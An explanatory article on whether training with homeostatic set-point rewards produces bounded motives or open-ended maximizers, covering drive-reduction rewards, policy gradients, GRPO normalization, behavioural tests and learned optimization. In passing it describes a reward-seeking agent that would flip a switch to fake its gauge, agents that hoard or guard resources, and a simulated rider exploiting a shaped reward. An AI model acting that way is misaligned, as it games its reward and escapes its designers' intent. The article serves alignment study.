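# Does training on set-point rewards produce bounded motives or maximizers?

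## Set-point rewards and how a policy is trained on them

Reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it takes well-rewarded actions more often. In many applications, more of the rewarded thing is always better, such as points in a game or clicks on an advertisement. A set-point reward is instead highest when some quantity, such as an energy store or a temperature, is at a target level, or is given for bringing the quantity closer to that level. Several researchers have proposed such rewards for AI systems, hoping to produce agents that pursue a goal up to a point and then stop. Whether training produces such agents depends on more than the reward.

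These rewards are modelled on homeostasis, the process by which organisms keep their internal conditions relatively stable as their surroundings change. Body temperature, blood glucose, fluid balance and blood sodium stay within narrow ranges, mostly through negative feedback, in which a departure from the range triggers a response that reverses it. The American physiologist Walter Cannon developed the theory in the 1920s and 1930s. Some responses are automatic, such as shivering. Others are behaviour, much of which an animal has to learn, because a fall in blood glucose carries no information about where to find food.

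### Drive and reward

The psychologist Clark Hull built a theory of motivation on this idea in the 1940s. He proposed that a need creates a drive, and that outcomes that reduce the drive reinforce the behaviour that led to them. Keramati and Gutkin (2011), in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, turned drive reduction into a reward that a learning algorithm can use. They gave a fuller account in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). They observed that feedback models of homeostasis explained why a hungry animal should eat but not how it learns a strategy for finding food, while reinforcement learning explained the learning but took the reward as given.

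Their construction has two steps. First comes the drive function D, which measures how far the animal's internal state lies from its set point. With several regulated variables, it raises the deviation of each to a power n, adds the results and takes the m-th root of the sum. Then comes the reward for an outcome, which is the amount by which the outcome reduces the drive:

r = D(h) − D(h')

Here h is the level before the outcome and h' is the level after it. An outcome earns a positive reward if it brings the level closer to the set point and a negative reward if it moves the level further away, whether the level starts above or below the set point.

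For example, a forager might have one internal variable, its energy level h, with a set point of 10. Its drive is the squared deviation, D(h) = (h − 10)². At each step it can eat, which raises the level by 2, or rest, which lowers it by 1. At level 4 the drive is 36. Eating takes the forager to level 6, where the drive is 16, so it gives a reward of +20. Resting takes it to level 3, where the drive is 49, so it gives a reward of −13. At level 10 the drive is zero and both actions increase it, so eating gives −4 and resting gives −1.

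| Energy level h | Reward for eating | Reward for resting |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +20 | −13 |
| 8 | +4 | −5 |
| 9 | 0 | −3 |
| 10 | −4 | −1 |
| 12 | −12 | +3 |

The same meal earns less reward as the forager fills up, and past level 9 the reward is negative. Animals also value food less as they become fuller. Keramati and Gutkin point out that food-deprived rats keep working for food when it takes more effort than better-fed rats will make. The reward also depends on the size of the meal. At level 4, a single meal of 6 units would earn 36, a meal of 12 units would overshoot the set-point by enough to earn nothing, and a meal of 14 units would earn −28. If the reward were hunger multiplied by the amount of food, it would keep rising linearly with meal size.

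Some designers penalize the deviation itself rather than rewarding its reduction, so the reward is −D(h'). At level 4, eating then earns −16 and resting earns −49. The gap is still 33, as it was between +20 and −13, because the two reward formulas differ only by D(h), which is the same for both actions.

A set-point reward can also be bounded around the wrong level. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin added a constant bonus T for tasty food, whatever the animal's energy level. They showed that with a squared drive, the bonus has the same effect on the reward for eating as raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the meal size. A bonus of 8 per meal would give the forager the same reward for eating as a set point of 12.

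### The proposal for AI

Roland Pihlakas, an AI safety researcher, has argued for goals of this kind since 2017. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* starts from the standard worry that an AI agent built to maximize some measure without limit will push it to extremes at the expense of everything else, as in the stock example of a machine that turns all available matter into paperclips. Pihlakas argues that organisms seldom behave this way because, for them, an excess harms the objective it was supposed to serve, and that an AI agent should therefore have the concepts of "enough" and "too much". Given the task of making 100 paperclips, a homeostatic agent would make about 100 and then idle, provided its other objectives were also near their targets.

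Pihlakas suggests a reward that is a weighted sum of negative squared deviations, one for each objective. Squaring penalizes one large deviation more than several small ones with the same total, so the agent does best by attending to whichever objective is furthest off. Pihlakas also expects such an agent to be easier to correct or shut down, since an agent that has reached its targets has little reason to resist new ones. The proposal has several open problems, which Pihlakas lists. An objective that the agent cannot satisfy stays furthest from its target and could absorb all its effort. Some objectives, such as accumulating money, have no natural set point and would sit alongside the bounded ones. And a need that keeps returning is bounded at each moment but not over time. The forager has such a need, since it has to eat one step in three for as long as it lives.

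In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) value the same design because it lets an agent or robot learn to meet several needs at once from a reward computed inside its own body. They are more interested in explaining animals and building autonomous machines than in limiting what the machines pursue.

Pihlakas describes how an agent with homeostatic goals would behave. But in reinforcement learning, a developer writes a reward function and an algorithm changes a neural network in response to the rewards, so the developer does not install goals directly.

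### How training changes the policy

The network's policy is its rule for choosing actions. The forager's policy takes the energy level as input and returns the probabilities of eating and resting. At the start of training, these probabilities are more or less arbitrary.

Training aims to increase the return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow an action, discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The first reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by γ, the third by γ², and so on. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward would count. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the forager starts at level 4. Three meals in a row bring it to level 10 and earn 20 + 0.9 × 12 + 0.81 × 4, or about 34. If it rests first and then eats twice, it earns −13 + 0.9 × 24 + 0.81 × 16, or about 21.6. Discounting favours closing a deficit early because later rewards add less to the return.

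Policy-gradient methods improve the policy directly from such returns. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, lets the current policy act for a while, records each action and the return that followed it, and then shifts the network's weights a little. Leaving out a discount weight, the update for one action a taken at level h is

θ ← θ + η · (G − b(h)) · ∇ log π(a | h)

Here θ is the network's weights, η is a small positive step size, G is the return after the action, and π(a | h) is the probability the policy gave that action at that level. The last factor, the gradient, is the direction in which moving the weights makes the action more probable. The number in front of it sets the sign and size of the move. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook, explains that in the version without b(h), a positive return makes the recorded behaviour more likely and a negative return makes it less likely.

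The term b(h) is a baseline, usually an estimate of the average return from that level. Subtracting it leaves an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better the action did than the policy does on average from there. For example, suppose the forager is at its set point, level 10, its policy eats half the time, and only immediate rewards count. Eating earns −4 and resting −1, so the average is −2.5. Resting has an advantage of +1.5 and eating of −1.5, so the update makes resting more likely even though its reward is negative. Without the baseline, each update at level 10 would make the sampled action less likely, with a stronger push against eating than against resting. Over many samples, updates with and without the baseline push the policy in the same direction, but those without it are much noisier. Noise is the main practical difficulty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes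 that the gradient is easy to write down but hard to estimate with low variance.

Most homeostatic agents so far have learned by other methods, which choose actions by estimating the value of each, but Yoshida and colleagues note that policy gradients fit the framework just as well. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) studies when agents learn to share food. Its agents were small neural networks with a memory. In one of the environments, a short corridor with food at one end, an agent's energy fell by 0.003 at every step and rose by 0.1 when it ate. The set point was 0, the drive was the squared energy level, and the reward was 100 times the reduction in drive. The agents observed their own energy level along with their surroundings. Without that input, a policy could eat when empty and stop when full only by inferring its energy level from its past actions.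 Yoshida and Man trained the networks with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a refinement of the update above that limits how far the policy can move in one round.

The same arithmetic applies beyond foraging. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the REINFORCE update, including the advantage, as a method for training language models, where the actions are pieces of text.

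### Reward, optimal policy and trained policy

"The forager is bounded" can be a claim about its reward, about the best possible policy for that reward, or about the trained network. People discussing set-point rewards easily confuse these claims.

The definition of the reward fixes its shape. Because D(h) = (h − 10)², a meal eaten at or above level 10 loses points, whether or not an agent ever trains on the reward.

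The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return. It depends only on the reward, the discount factor and the environment. For the forager, the optimal policy is to eat at level 9 or below and rest at level 10 or above, so the forager soon cycles endlessly through levels 10, 9 and 11. Keramati and Gutkin proved that, along any path that ends at the set point, the discounted sum of drive-reduction rewards equals the starting drive minus (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of the drives along the way. The starting drive is fixed, so a policy that maximizes reward also minimizes deviation. The proof requires γ to be below 1, because without discounting, the gains and losses along the path cancel.

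Even an optimal policy may not stop at the set point, because the best level to stop at also depends on the agent's circumstances. Suppose the forager is at level 10 and will find no food for the six steps after this one. Its squared deviations over the seven steps add up to 140 if it rests now, but only 35 if it eats now and overshoots to 12. Animals also correct for deviations in advance. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which a cue regularly preceded an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared, and when the cue came without the injection on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal. Their simulated agent learned the same anticipatory response from a drive-reduction reward.

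The trained policy is the network that exists when training ends. Its behaviour depends on the reward, its initial weights, how long training ran and which situations came up. The update formula contains only actions that the policy took, at levels it reached. In Yoshida and Man's corridor, the episode ended whenever either agent's energy left the range from −1 to 1, so training never recorded an action at an energy level of 3. Keramati and Gutkin's simulations had no such cut-off, but most levels still went unvisited. One agent, free to drift in either direction, never moved more than 40 units from its set point in a million trials. Keramati and Gutkin count this as a strength of the theory, since an animal cannot safely learn about lethal temperatures by trying them. It also means that the agent had no experience of what to do further from its set point.

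If the policy is a table with a separate entry for each level, entries for levels not visited in training keep their initial values. A neural network uses the same weights at every level, so an update made at level 4 also changes what the network does at level 12. That change may bring the network closer to the optimal policy or move it further away. A network can match the optimal policy at every level visited in training and differ from it at all other levels.

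A set-point reward peaks at the target, so the optimal policy stays as close to the target as circumstances allow. It is uncertain whether gradient updates build that limit into the trained policy or build in something else that earned the same rewards during training. The theorem about reward and stability does not resolve this, because it compares paths and does not cover how a network generalizes.

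## What counts as a bounded motive in a trained policy

Suppose a developer trains the forager only in deficit states, at levels from 0 to 8, and the finished policy eats at every one of them. No policy could do better at those levels, but policies with very different dispositions would do equally well:

- A habit. The policy eats wherever it usually eats, whatever its energy level.
- A bounded motive. The policy eats until its energy is close to the set point and then stops, in new situations as well as familiar ones.
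- A maximizer of the bounded score, or score maximizer. The policy stops eating at the set point but keeps working to make its level more certain, because that raises its expected score.
- An open-ended maximizer of food, or food maximizer. The policy gets more food however much it already has.
- A reward-seeker. The policy does whatever it believes will earn reward, which in training happened to be eating.

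The score maximizer is easy to mistake for a policy with a bounded motive. A forager at level 10 might have a 1% chance that its food supply will fail and leave it at level 4, where the drive is 36. That risk adds 0.36 to its expected drive. A store of food that cuts the chance to 0.1% reduces the figure to 0.036, and a second store that cuts it to 0.01% reduces it to 0.0036. Each store helps a tenth as much as the one before but always helps a little, so a policy that maximized only the expected score would keep building them. If the effort of building each store took 0.01 points off the score, the forager would build two and stop. A policy with a bounded motive would stop even without that penalty, because a level near 10 with a good chance of staying there is already enough.

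The optimal policy for a set-point reward is itself a score maximizer. In the forager's simple world, the gauge is exact and the only actions are eating and resting, so this policy can do nothing to make its level more certain and behaves just like a policy with a bounded motive. The two behave differently only in environments that offer some way to reduce risk.

### Four tests

More observations in deficit states would not separate the five dispositions, since all of them predict the same action there. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Bayes' rule to compare two descriptions of a system, as a "device" with a fixed response to each input and as an "agent" that usually picks the best action for some goal. The method starts at even odds and updates on each action. To apply it to the forager, suppose that each disposition produces its characteristic action 95% of the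 time. A thousand meals at level 4 then leave the odds between a habit and a bounded motive unchanged, while a single rest at level 14 multiplies the odds in favour of the bounded motive by 0.95/0.05, or 19.

One useful test is to start the agent in surplus. At level 14, eating loses 20 points and resting gains 7. An agent acting from habit and a food maximizer both eat, while the other three types of agent rest.

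A policy could pass that test with two habits, eating when the gauge reads below 10 and resting when it reads above. A tester can detect this by moving the set point. If the tester lowers it to 6 while the forager is at level 8, a policy that aims at the set point rests, while a policy with the two habits still eats. This second test is fair only if the policy observes the set point and training varied it. Otherwise, a policy with a bounded motive for level 10 cannot detect the change.

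*EVOKE* (2026) describes a similar test of language-model agents, using 812 pairs of goals in games the agents had not seen in training. The two goals in each pair came with the same situation, history and available actions but required different actions. The initial policy chose correctly for both goals in only 19.5% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random choice. In more than half of its errors, it picked the action that suited the other goal. Further training on examples with altered goals more than doubled its success rate, so the low initial rate was not a fixed limit of the model.

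Another test is to offer unlimited free food in a new place. A forager acting from habit returns to its usual feeding spot. A food maximizer moves to the new supply and never stops eating. A forager with a bounded motive eats until it is full and then idles, while a score maximizer eats until it is full and then stockpiles food or guards the supply.

Finally, a tester can offer a way to change the reading without eating. Suppose the reward depends on the gauge, and a switch sets the gauge to 10. At level 4, flipping the switch cuts the measured drive from 36 to 0 and earns 36 points, whereas a meal earns 20. A reward-seeker that understood this would flip the switch and stay hungry. But so would a policy with a bounded motive for the reading itself, which the agent may have acquired because energy and reading always moved together in training. The tester could distinguish the two policies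 by telling the agent that its reward no longer depends on the gauge, since only the reward-seeker would then lose interest in the switch. A network as small as the forager's probably has no beliefs about reward, and researchers disagree about whether larger networks come to value reward.

| Disposition | Start at level 14 | At level 8, lower the set point to 6 | Free food in a new place | Switch that sets the gauge to 10 |
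|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Eats | Eats | Returns to the old place | Ignores it |
| Bounded motive | Rests | Rests | Fills up, then idles | Ignores it, if the motive is for energy |
| Score maximizer | Rests | Rests | Fills up, then secures the supply | Ignores it, if the score is for energy |
| Food maximizer | Eats | Eats | Eats or hoards without limit | Ignores it |
| Reward-seeker | Rests | Rests, if it believes the reward has changed | Fills up, then secures its reward | Flips it |

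### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists have used a version of the surplus test on animals for more than forty years. A hungry rat that presses a lever for food might do so to get the food or simply because the lever is there. Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), trained hungry rats to press for sucrose pellets, then made the pellets aversive by pairing them with injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Other experimenters instead let rats eat their fill, which puts them in surplus.

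The experimenters then return the rats to the lever and count the presses without delivering any food. If the rats could taste the pellets, they might learn to stop pressing during the test, and the result would not show what they had learned before. According to *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018), a rat should press less only if it knows that pressing produces this food and can judge the food by its current needs. The equivalent precaution for an artificial agent is to freeze the network's weights before the test.

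After moderate training, rats press less for devalued food than for food they still like. After extensive training, they keep pressing for the devalued food, which researchers call a habit. Dickinson argued in 1985 that this happens because an overtrained animal no longer experiences any link between changes in how much it presses and changes in how much food it gets, not because of the amount of training itself. In support, he noted that even brief training produces habits if pressing more does little to increase the reward. If that is right, the range of situations in training may matter more than its length. For example, a forager that was hungry every time it found food in training would never have lost points by eating.

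An animal can fail the test and still have a goal. Rats that learn to press for a new food while full do not press more when they are later hungry, unless they have first tasted the food while hungry. They appear to need experience of what the food is worth in each state. A forager that has never been in surplus may fail the test for the same reason.

The overtraining effect has been hard to reproduce in people. Tricomi and colleagues reported it in 2009, in a study of 31 people who pressed keys for two snacks and then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. Those with three days of practice kept pressing for the unwanted snack more than those with one day. De Wit and colleagues then tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to produce habits by overtraining, and failed each time, including in two experiments that closely followed the 2009 study. In another of the five, 74 students pressed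 foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists, with either 2 or 33 practice trials for each signal. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, which made one pedal useless. The students with more practice were no more likely to keep pressing it.

Two later teams also failed to reproduce the effect, and suggested that most people may form habits within a day, leaving nothing for further training to add. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that many participants still wanted the snack. They replaced the snacks with diamonds and gold bars worth money, trained 107 students for one or three days, and then announced that gold would now lose them money. Both groups pressed for gold much less. Of the overtrained students, 40 out of 52 clearly adjusted their behaviour, compared with 31 out of 55 in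 the other group, the opposite of what the overtraining effect predicts. Students whose ratings of the two prizes had diverged less also tended to change their pressing less (a correlation of 0.32). Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found similar but weaker correlations in the two earlier teams' data.

Experimenters had therefore often mistaken a goal for a habit because they had failed to devalue the goal. Someone testing the forager could make the same mistake. If a policy eats when the gauge reads 14, the network may be processing that value incorrectly because it never occurred in training.

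The failures do not show that people have no habits. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* suggests that measurable habits may take weeks or months of repetition to form, and notes that even the animal result does not always replicate. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) reported that the other standard test, which reverses the contingency so that responding prevents the reward, also fails to detect habit formation in people (*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*). In other experiments, people forced to respond very quickly showed habits that they overrode when they had more time. A devaluation test therefore shows which disposition controls behaviour under the conditions of the test, and a different disposition may control it under other conditions.

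### Whether a maximizer has to search

All of these tests are behavioural. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) contrasts them with mechanistic methods, which look for goals in a system's internal states, and finds problems with both. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known mechanistic definition, under which a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the search for a good design.

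A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible network weights. If it produces a network that also searches, the network is a learned optimizer, or "mesa-optimizer". The developer chooses the training criterion, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base objective. The network's own criterion, the mesa-objective, is whatever training happened to produce. In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to aim for doors or for red things, and we can only tell which by testing it in a maze with blue doors.

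A forager that was a learned optimizer would predict the result of each sequence of meals and rests and pick the sequence with the best score. Its internal score might be closeness to level 10 or total food eaten. When its level is low, the forager can pick the same plan under either score.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can produce networks that plan. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The network had no built-in model of the game. Simple classifiers applied to its internal activity could predict which way it would later push a box off each square. The researchers watched it form a route, detect that the route was blocked and replace it. When they altered the internal plan, the agent's behaviour changed to match.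 The procedure resembled a search running forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. Bush and colleagues define planning as forming plans, evaluating their predicted consequences and acting on them. This is close to Hubinger and colleagues' definition but does not require an explicitly represented objective.

Search need not be open-ended. In Sokoban, the agent has nothing left to achieve once four boxes stand on four targets. A policy can also be open-ended without searching. A forager that always walks to the nearest food and eats it will consume as much as it can reach, though its network only turns what it sees into a direction of movement. *Malign generalization without internal search* makes a similar point about agents that switch between learned rules of thumb, which can competently pursue the wrong thing in a new setting without comparing plans.

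Hubinger and colleagues focus on search because they expect it to produce coherent objectives, but they acknowledge in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Abram Demski objected in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that their definition leaves out powerful systems that steer toward an outcome without comparing alternatives. His examples include plants and guided missiles.

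A maximizing disposition can persist through more changes in the environment if the policy uses search, though it does not require search. If a wall blocks the direct path to the food, the forager that walks toward the nearest food gets stuck, while one that searches for routes can find a way round.

### The thermostat, target states and success metrics

A thermostat turns on the heating when a room is colder than its target and turns it off when the room is warm enough. It does this without search, and it passes two of the forager's tests, since it stops heating in a warm room and follows the dial to a new target. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain a description in terms of beliefs and goals. Orseau and colleagues explain that it is a borderline case because its mechanical description, "if the temperature is below the target, start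 heating", is about as simple as its goal description, "keep the temperature close to the target". For a network that plays Go well, a mechanical description would list a huge number of weights, while the goal description is just that it plays to win, even if the network reacts to each position without looking ahead.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) classifies a system as an agent if it would adapt its behaviour when the consequences of its actions changed. An installed thermostat is not an agent on its own, because it would not adapt to a change in the heater. The thermostat and its designers together count as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Similarly, reinforcement-learning training counts as an agent, but a policy whose weights no longer change generally does not.

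A thermostat stops heating a cold room only because heating warms it. If the heater were rewired to cool the room, the thermostat would run it forever. Likewise, a forager that stops eating at level 10 would eat forever if food began to lower its gauge. Boundedness is therefore a matter of degree, and depends on how many kinds of new situation it holds in.

The word "goal" is also ambiguous. *Two Notions of a Goal*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes target states, which an agent's actions aim to bring about, from success metrics, which the agent uses to judge how valuable a state is. The forager's target state might be an energy level near 10, and its success metric might be −(h − 10)². A rocket locked on a target is a clear example of an agent with a target state. Richard Ngo points out in *On Goal-Models* (2026) that the rocket checks whether it is on course and corrects itself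 without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction.

A policy with a bounded motive has a target state and can stop when it judges that it has arrived there. A score maximizer instead compares the options still open to it, and one of them may always have a slightly higher expected value, even if the score has a ceiling.

Replacing the squared deviation with a pass mark still leaves a maximizer with more to gain. Suppose the metric is 1 when the level is between 9 and 11 and 0 otherwise. A policy that maximizes the metric's expected value gains by raising the probability of success from 99% to 99.9%, and then to 99.99%. A policy would stop only if its rule for choosing treated some probability as good enough. A learned optimizer could have such a rule, for instance if its search ended at the first acceptable plan. Whether a motive is bounded therefore depends on how the policy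 chooses as well as on the shape of its metric.

### Natural selection and hunger

A policy may end up acting on a different criterion from the one used to train it. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with evolution. To a first approximation, natural selection favours organisms with greater inclusive genetic fitness, meaning those that leave more copies of their genes, counting copies carried by relatives. But most people do not care how common their genes are, and some decide not to have children.

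The same comparison applies to boundedness. Natural selection has no set point for offspring, and variants that leave more descendants displace those that leave fewer. Yet this open-ended criterion produced a bounded motive, hunger, which a meal satisfies. Eating more than it needs takes an animal time and adds weight it has to carry, so an animal that stops can leave more descendants than one that does not.

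| | Bounded motive | Open-ended motive |
|---|---|---|
| **Open-ended criterion** | Natural selection produces hunger that ends with a meal | A reward for every point in a game produces a policy that always seeks more points |
| **Bounded criterion** | A set-point reward produces a forager that stops near its target | A set-point reward produces a forager that seeks food whatever its level |

Hunger is evidence for only one of these four combinations. It shows that a motive can differ in shape from the criterion that produced it, but not that a bounded criterion ever produces an open-ended motive, which would be a case of goal misgeneralization. Hubinger and colleagues themselves describe the evolutionary comparison as an evocative analogy that would not stand up to intense scrutiny. Selection acts on genes, which build a brain that goes on learning, whereas gradient training adjusts the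 weights that produce the behaviour. Selection also acted on well-fed animals as well as hungry ones, so eating too much could leave them with fewer descendants. In contrast, a forager trained only at levels from 0 to 8 is never penalized for eating more than it needs.

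## What the gradient carries of the set point

The forager's network never receives the drive function. During training, the algorithm sums the rewards into a return, subtracts a baseline, and often rescales the result. It then uses this number to adjust the weights of the network, whose only input is what the forager observes. Information about how much is enough can be lost at each step, even if training includes surplus as well as hunger.

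### The cap on total reward

Drive-reduction rewards form a telescoping sum, in which every intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels. If the level passes through h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on up to h_T, the undiscounted total is

[D(h₀) − D(h₁)] + [D(h₁) − D(h₂)] + … + [D(h_{T−1}) − D(h_T)] = D(h₀) − D(h_T)

A drive is never negative, so the total reward cannot exceed the starting drive. A forager that starts at level 4 can earn at most 36, and three meals earn the full amount in rewards of 20, 12 and 4. After that, the forager can only lose points and win them back. For example, moving from level 10 to 9, then to 11 and back to 10 earns −1, 0 and +1.

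Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, proved that the same cap holds for any policy and any discount factor. One way to write the discounted return is

D(h₀) − (1 − γ) · [D(h₁) + γD(h₂) + … + γ^(T−1) D(h_T)] − γ^T D(h_T)

The last term extends Keramati and Gutkin's theorem to paths that end away from the set point. The cap holds even for an agent that can reset its needs to zero, because zero is still a valid drive. Metoyer's agents began each episode with three needs at 0.5, for a total drive of 0.75, so they could earn at most 0.75 by acting on their needs.

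The cap exists only because the reward also subtracts points when the forager's drive rises. Suppose a designer rewarded the forager for each meal that reduced its drive but subtracted nothing for the hunger that builds up between meals. The forager could eat at level 4 for 20 points, rest twice to get back to level 4, and repeat this forever. When the reward does subtract points for hunger, the two rests lose 9 and 11 points, so the cycle earns nothing.

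Klassen (2016), in slides on reward shaping, describes a simulated bicycle rider that learned to ride in circles because its designers rewarded progress toward a goal without penalizing movement away from it. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces such bugs to bonuses that do not come from a potential, which is a fixed number for each state, like the height of each point on a hill. The paper proves that a designer can add a bonus for moving between states without changing which policies are optimal, so long as the bonus is a difference in potential. Any other kind of bonus may make a worse policy optimal.

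With discounting, the permitted bonus is γ times the new potential minus the old one. If the potential is the negative of the drive, the bonus is D(h) − γD(h'). A drive-reduction reward consists of this bonus and a remainder:

D(h) − D(h') = [D(h) − γD(h')] − (1 − γ)D(h')

Over a long episode, the discounted sum of the bracketed terms is the starting drive. This is the same whichever action the forager takes first, so the baseline removes it. The preference for staying near the set point comes from the remaining term, a penalty on deviation multiplied by 1 − γ. Adding a drive-reduction reward to the reward for another task therefore in effect subtracts one hundredth of the drive at each step when γ = 0.99, and nothing when γ = 1.

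Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves a related result for algorithms that learn the value of each action. A learner that receives a potential-based bonus, such as the bracketed part of the reward, makes the same updates as one that receives no bonus but starts with different value estimates.

If the reward is instead −D at every step, time away from the target lowers the total reward even without discounting. For example, suppose two foragers start at level 4 and act for 102 steps. The first eats three meals immediately and then cycles around level 10. The second cycles through levels 4, 3 and 2 for 99 steps and eats enough to reach level 10 only at the end.

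| Reward | Eats straight away | Stays hungry for 99 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Drive reduction, γ = 1 | 36 | 36 |
| Drive reduction, γ = 0.99 | 35.4 | 4.6 |
| −D at every step, γ = 1 | −86 | −4,937 |

Without discounting, a drive-reduction reward gives the same total whether an agent eats promptly or after a long period of hunger. Designers still have a practical reason to use it. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida et al., 2021) compared the homeostatic rewards from earlier studies and found that those based on the difference in drive performed best. They may be easier to learn from because a meal that reduces drive earns a positive reward at once, whereas under −D a hungry forager gets a negative reward whatever it does.

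### Learning from differences between actions

Because the algorithm subtracts a baseline, a reward of zero does not teach an agent to stop. At level 9, eating earns the forager nothing, but resting costs it 3 points, so training makes eating more likely. If only immediate rewards count, the reward for eating exceeds the reward for resting by

D(h − 1) − D(h + 2) = 57 − 6h

The difference is 33 at level 4, 3 at level 9 and −3 at level 10. The set point affects the update only through this difference, and the forager can learn where to stop only from the change of sign between levels 9 and 10.

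When all the actions sampled at a level get the same score, every advantage is zero and the update doesn't change the policy. This matters for designs that treat surplus as harmless. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of homeostatic regulation that penalizes only deficits, on the grounds that a sated agent would not work to make itself hungry again. For the forager, this would mean a drive of zero at level 10 and above. At level 12, eating and resting would both earn nothing, so if only immediate rewards count, the forager would learn nothing there. It would keep doing whatever its initial weights or its training at lower levels led it to do, which might well be to eat.

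Under this reward, eating another meal is never worse than not eating, and it can be better if later rewards count too. A forager that sometimes fails to eat in time gains a little from a meal at level 12, because the extra energy postpones its next deficit.

An agent that rates its options as equally good may still move. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained an agent on a small grid to avoid ending with less than a certain total reward. They explain that errors in its estimates could make every move appear to avoid a shortfall. The agent then picked moves at random, as it was programmed to do for all ties, and in some episodes it ended with nothing.

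They also describe a task in which an agent can collect a reward and finish, or wait. If its objective is only to end with a total above zero, collecting after any finite number of steps is as good as collecting now, so an agent that always breaks the tie by waiting never collects. A pass mark can therefore remove an agent's reason to act, as well as its reason to continue after passing.

Ties are also common when developers train language models. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) points out that a group in which every response is correct produces no useful advantage. Adding artificial failures to the group creates one, and adding more makes it larger, but larger advantages did not improve performance.

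Once the forager rests on every visit to level 10, no further update reinforces resting there. Updates at other levels still change the shared weights and could make the forager start eating at level 10 again. Training would then correct the error, as long as the forager still visited that level.

### Normalization and the size of the stakes

Many training methods divide advantages by their standard deviation, which keeps the size of the updates similar when rewards have different scales. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares three methods that differ in this step. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group. Dr. GRPO leaves out this division and also changes the normalization by response length. DAPO drops groups whose rewards are all equal.

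Suppose the forager samples four actions at level 4 and four at level 10, eating twice and resting twice at each level, and GRPO treats the four actions at each level as a group.

| Level | Action | Reward | Reward minus group mean | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Eat, twice | +20 | +16.5 | +1 |
| 4 | Rest, twice | −13 | −16.5 | −1 |
| 10 | Eat, twice | −4 | −1.5 | −1 |
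| 10 | Rest, twice | −1 | +1.5 | +1 |

The choice at level 4 carries 11 times the weight of the choice at level 10 before the division, and the same weight after it. The signs do not change, so the forager still learns to rest at level 10, and may learn it faster. But the update no longer reflects how little that choice matters. A squared drive is almost flat near its minimum, so small deviations are nearly harmless. With normalization by group, a forager that could choose very small meals might receive as strong a push to correct a deviation of 0.01 as to correct a deviation of 6.

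This loss does not depend on the details of the forager. *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that any reward with only two possible values gives the same normalized advantages, whatever the values are. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes that with two samples, only the sign of the difference remains. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) works out a case with eight samples. If one response scores higher than seven equal ones, it receives an advantage of 2.47 however small the margin, the same as if it had succeeded and the other seven had failed.

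*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of one group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and another with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Normalization can make the two groups look much the same because it divides by the spread of rewards within each group. In the paper's experiment with graded rewards, training without this division improved faster and reached higher peak rewards.

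Normalization also amplifies noise where rewards differ little. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error in a normalized update, and this bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards for that prompt. The forager's reward variance is 272.25 at level 4 and 2.25 at level 10. If the rewards were equally noisy at both levels, the bound would be 121 times higher at level 10. Noise could determine which action the update favours close to the set point.

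The effect is weaker if the algorithm normalizes across a batch that mixes many situations, as in Metoyer's experiments. If the eight samples in the table formed one batch, dividing by their standard deviation of about 11.7 would give advantages of 1.41 at level 4 and 0.13 at level 10, so the ratio would remain 11 to 1. But as the forager gets better at staying near its set point, its batches eventually contain only small advantages, and dividing by their small standard deviation enlarges them. Metoyer found that normalization affected whether agents learned to repeat rewarded actions pointlessly in only one of two tasks.

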